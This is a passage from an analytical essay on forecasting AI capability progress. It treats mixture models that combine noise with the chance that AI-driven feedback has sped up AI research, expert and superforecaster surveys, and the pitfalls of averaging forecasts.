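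Anthropic already collects much of this data. According to thezvi, the data METR could study included past algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and records of which staff had contributed to progress. The main obstacle is therefore secrecy rather than cost, though companies might be able to publish yearly growth rates without revealing the techniques behind them.

An outlier, a faster trend with causes other than AI, and feedback should each leave a different pattern in these data:

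| Measurement | Outlier | Faster trend from other causes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | One jump, then the old slope | A steeper, steady slope | A slope that rises as AI improves, unless difficulty offsets it |
| Algorithmic efficiency, allowing for staff and compute | One jump at most | Steady growth, faster if a new technique is the cause | Faster growth after each better model |
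| Share of research led by AI | No change needed | No change needed | Rises before scores speed up |
| Useful code per person | No change needed | No change needed | Rises with each better model |
| Measured research uplift | No lasting rise needed | No change needed | Rises before scores speed up |
| Success on real research tasks | One jump at most | Steady improvement | Improvement that speeds up, until models reach the ceiling |
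| Perplexity at a fixed amount of compute | One drop at most | A steady fall, faster if a new technique is the cause | A fall that speeds up |

None of these measurements is enough to show feedback by itself, because the amount of code and the share of AI-led work could rise without affecting progress, and the scores could rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Evidence for feedback is strongest when AI's measured help rises first, algorithmic efficiency then grows faster, and the next model helps more than the last. If the help rises once and levels off, AI has sped up progress but won't keep accelerating it.

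A model can't help create itself, so Mythos's high score can't be the result of research that Mythos did, although such research can contribute to its successors' scores. Likewise, the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025 must have come from earlier AI systems or from something else.

A company could also measure the effect directly by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams for two months and comparing how much each half improved algorithmic efficiency. If the new model were five ECI points better, research effort would roughly double if it grew 15% per point, and rise by about half if it grew 9%. The teams would have to share computers fairly and keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial. Even then, a few lucky discoveries could hide the difference, and a company racing its competitors might not want to keep its best model from half its researchers.

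## Combining the odds from noise with the odds of a new mechanism

The public evidence doesn't show whether feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of a jump without knowing which process will produce next year's scores. The usual solution is a mixture, which averages the chance of a jump under each process, weighted by the probability of that process.

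### The mixture and its crossover

With two processes, the price is

P(jump) = (1 − q) × P(old) + q × P(new),

where q is the chance that the drift has changed by the start of the year, P(old) is the noise price and P(new) is the chance of the jump under the new process.

For a 45-point year, P(old) is 0.46% with Student-t noise. Suppose the new drift is 45 points a year. The expected gain then equals the jump, and good and bad luck are equally likely, so P(new) is 50%. A 10% chance of this change adds 5 percentage points to the price:

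| Chance that the drift is now 45 | Price with normal noise | Price with Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a billion | 0.46% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.96% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

With Student-t noise, the two terms are equal when q is about 0.9%. Above that, the combined probability depends mainly on q, which we can't estimate from the scatter around the old trend. The choice of noise model changes the combined probability by a factor of nearly five million when q is zero, but by less than a tenth when q is 10%.

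The size and date of the change matter too. If the drift rises only to 30, P(new) is 2.9% with Student-t noise, and a 10% chance of the change adds about 0.2 points. If the drift jumps to 45 on a random date during the year, P(new) falls to about 9% because part of the year passes at the old pace, and the crossover rises to about 5%. So the main question for the next twelve months is whether the change has already happened.

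### Counting past breaks

One way to estimate q is from the frequency of past breaks. The ECI record covers less than five years and contains one probable break, in April 2024, which suggests a rate of about 20% a year. But that break only about doubled the drift. If one break in ten triples the drift, the chance of a tripling is 2% a year. If one in fifty does, the chance is 0.4%. The 0.9% crossover lies between these estimates, and we can't tell which is more accurate from a record that contains no tripling.

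Older technologies give a much lower rate. In AI Impacts' data, large robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of trend, and about as many trends had a sharp change of pace as had one of these discontinuities. This suggests a rate of very roughly 0.1% a year for sharp changes of pace. However, some of these changes were far larger than a tripling, such as the fourteenfold change in superconductors.

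A forecaster could also estimate the odds of an event from the number of years it has failed to happen. Open Philanthropy tried this for AGI, which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research began, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious goal.

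Open Philanthropy therefore chose a starting chance by looking at other ambitious technologies. If the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year, then after 64 years of failure it is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% for the period up to 2036. Other versions use researchers' working years or increases in compute instead of calendar years. Combining the versions gave a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

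An 8% chance over 16 years is about 0.5% a year, and an 18% chance is about 1.2%. These rates again fall on either side of the crossover. But AGI is a different event from a tripled drift, the calculation uses no evidence from after 2020, and Open Philanthropy set the weights on the different versions "using intuition".

### Building the chance from a structural model

A structural model can divide q into two parts:

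q = P(AI has taken over the research) × P(the drift triples, if it has).

For the second part, Forethought estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software progress must be five times as fast to triple the overall rate. Treating Forethought's range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 70% chance of that. A tripling is then more likely to come from automation than from noise if the chance that AI has already taken over the research is above about 1.3%.

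The forecaster needs the full range of each elasticity, because central estimates can hide the risk. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures are below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so a forecast based only on them would give it no chance. The AI Futures Project's median case doesn't accelerate through better research judgement alone either, but 38% of its simulations do. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model.

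These ranges still contain a lot of judgement, but a structural model lets people argue about each part separately. Someone who learns that experiments need more compute than expected can lower the second probability without changing the first.

### METR's forecasting pilot

In a survey published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters directly about a threefold acceleration. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done research in machine learning.

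The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Participants had to imagine a team with the older model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them. The growth in effective compute is the factor by which this team would have to increase its compute to match the newer model. For example, if the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. No single benchmark can compare models so far apart, so participants also had to imagine a panel of experts judging the models by their economic value.

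This question produced the medians quoted earlier, 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

METR also asked what participants would forecast if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%, so METR concludes that this result would resolve most of the disagreement. Oddly, the experts' median barely moved. Perhaps they already expected AI to reach that level, or the median of eight answers is too crude to show a change. Better results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have given both groups little new information because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

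The medians correspond to about 6.5% and 2.5% a year when spread evenly over the 40 months from the survey to the end of 2028. Both are above the 0.9% crossover, but 2.5% is below the 5% crossover for a change on a random date in the coming year.

These figures are a loose guide to the probability of a 45-point year. The fast pace had to hold on average for two years, which is harder to achieve than a single fast year. But a tripling equals 45 points a year only if the starting pace is 15. Before April 2024 the ECI was rising by about 8 points a year, so tripling the survey's baseline could mean only about 25 points a year, which is easier to reach.

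METR found signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently, and on several questions participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

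### Forecasts since the pilot

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a larger panel related questions in a survey from late 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

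This looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Still, experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so their odds of a threefold acceleration may be too low. They could, however, underestimate steady progress and still judge the chance of a sudden change correctly.

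The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than the panel had predicted nine months earlier. Even so, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050.

Some individual forecasters have changed their views much more. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how members of the AI Futures Project reacted to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI system able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Members of the group now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that had just occurred. thezvi agrees that AI could take over AI research in 2027 but puts the chance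 below 50%.

At least one forecast moved the other way in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at roughly 25% at the beginning of that year. After eight months of evidence, it roughly halved the probability of full automation within three years.

The November forecasts put q far above the crossover, but they aren't independent estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about such risks as a small circle whose premises others dispute. The members of the AI Futures Project were also responding mainly to one heavily redacted report.

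### Is the added probability arbitrary?

A critic could object that anyone can invent a mechanism, give it a 2% chance and outweigh all the data. This is partly true. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says that nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go, and that it could stall for lack of compute or "go vertical".

Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

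However, a forecaster who leaves out the mechanism is in effect assigning it a probability of zero, which is hard to defend when informed people disagree. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts discussed whether AI could soon take over AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says some observers expect this to bring rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

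Disagreement alone doesn't put q above the crossover. Someone who gives the first view a 5% chance of being right and, if it is right, a 10% chance that the change arrives by the start of a particular year, gets a q of 0.5%. At that q, most of the price still comes from Student-t noise.

As with the peso, a few quiet years can rule out only very high estimates of q. If the chance of a change were 10% a year, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing none in ten years. Forecasters who want earlier feedback on their judgement could also predict things that happen more often, such as how much each new model speeds up research.

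### When the list of alternatives is incomplete

Two processes may be too few to explain an acceleration. Todd considers several explanations for the apparent speed-up at Anthropic in early 2026. The company may have been behind on the ECI and caught up, or it may have trained an unusually large model, which would bring future gains forward. AI may have been learning general skills that make it improve ever faster on long tasks. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, which he doubts.

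These explanations imply different results for the following year. Catching up is a one-time gain, and bringing future gains forward could make the next year slower than usual. The mixture can include each of them:

P(jump) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + wₙ × Pₙ,

where each process has its own price P, and the weights w add up to 1.

Omitting a slower process changes the estimated probability of a jump only slightly, while omitting a faster one can cause a much larger error. With Student-t noise and no chance of a faster drift, a 20% chance that the drift has fallen to 5 points a year lowers the probability of a 45-point year only from 0.46% to 0.41%.

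The forecaster can also reserve some weight for processes that nobody has thought of. The probability of a sudden acceleration under those processes is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%. If they have a weight of 2%, and the rest of the mixture gives a probability of 5.4%, the total probability is between 5.3% and 7.3%.

The AI Futures Project allowed for unknown errors by adjusting its forecasts by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for an important automation milestone, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes or leave out a shortage of data. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model and was glad he did. The evidence of November 2026 then moved his forecasts earlier, so unknown errors don't always make a forecast too early.

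### What an average can hide

Suppose six forecasters give a change of mechanism a 0.1% chance and four give it 20%. The mean is about 8%, far above the crossover, but the median is 0.1%, far below it. If one of the six switched to 20%, the median would jump to about 10%, so a median can depend on one person. A single figure can also hide disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

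Averaging the camps' forecasts before updating them can also exaggerate the effect of new evidence. Suppose the two camps are equal in size, and new evidence favours a change by 100 to 1. The sceptics' 0.1% rises to about 9% and the others' 20% to about 96%, for an average of 53%. Updating the camps' initial average of 10% would instead give 92%, even though half of the forecasters would still think a change unlikely.

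The same problem arises when a forecaster combines methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes separate forecasts, including ones based on research uplift and on revenue, then combines them in a weighted mixture. Publishing the separate results and weights lets readers see whether the methods agree. It also lets anyone who distrusts benchmark trends, as Naam does, give them less weight and recalculate the combined forecast.

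### Where noise still supplies most of the price

The importance of the new mechanism depends on the size of the jump. With a 2% chance that the drift is now 45 and Student-t noise around both drifts, the two terms of the mixture are:

| Gain in a year | Contribution of the old process | Contribution of the new process |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 points | 19% | 2.0% |
| At least 25 points | 6.8% | 2.0% |
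| At least 30 points | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| At least 35 points | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| At least 45 points | 0.45% | 1.0% |

Noise accounts for most of the probability of gains up to about 32 points, so a company planning for a somewhat better year than usual can learn a lot from past volatility. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest that estimates based on past volatility can be reasonably reliable. The noise model also gives the chance of a disappointing year. With the old drift, the chance of gaining 5 points or fewer is about 2% under normal noise and 7% under the Student-t, and a possible acceleration adds almost nothing to either figure.

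The noise model also determines how often a warning rule gives false alarms. Suppose a regulator treats any 30-point year as a sign of feedback and watches ten companies whose noise is independent. If nothing has changed, at least one company will set off the alarm in about one year in 75 under normal noise, but in about one year in four under Student-t noise.
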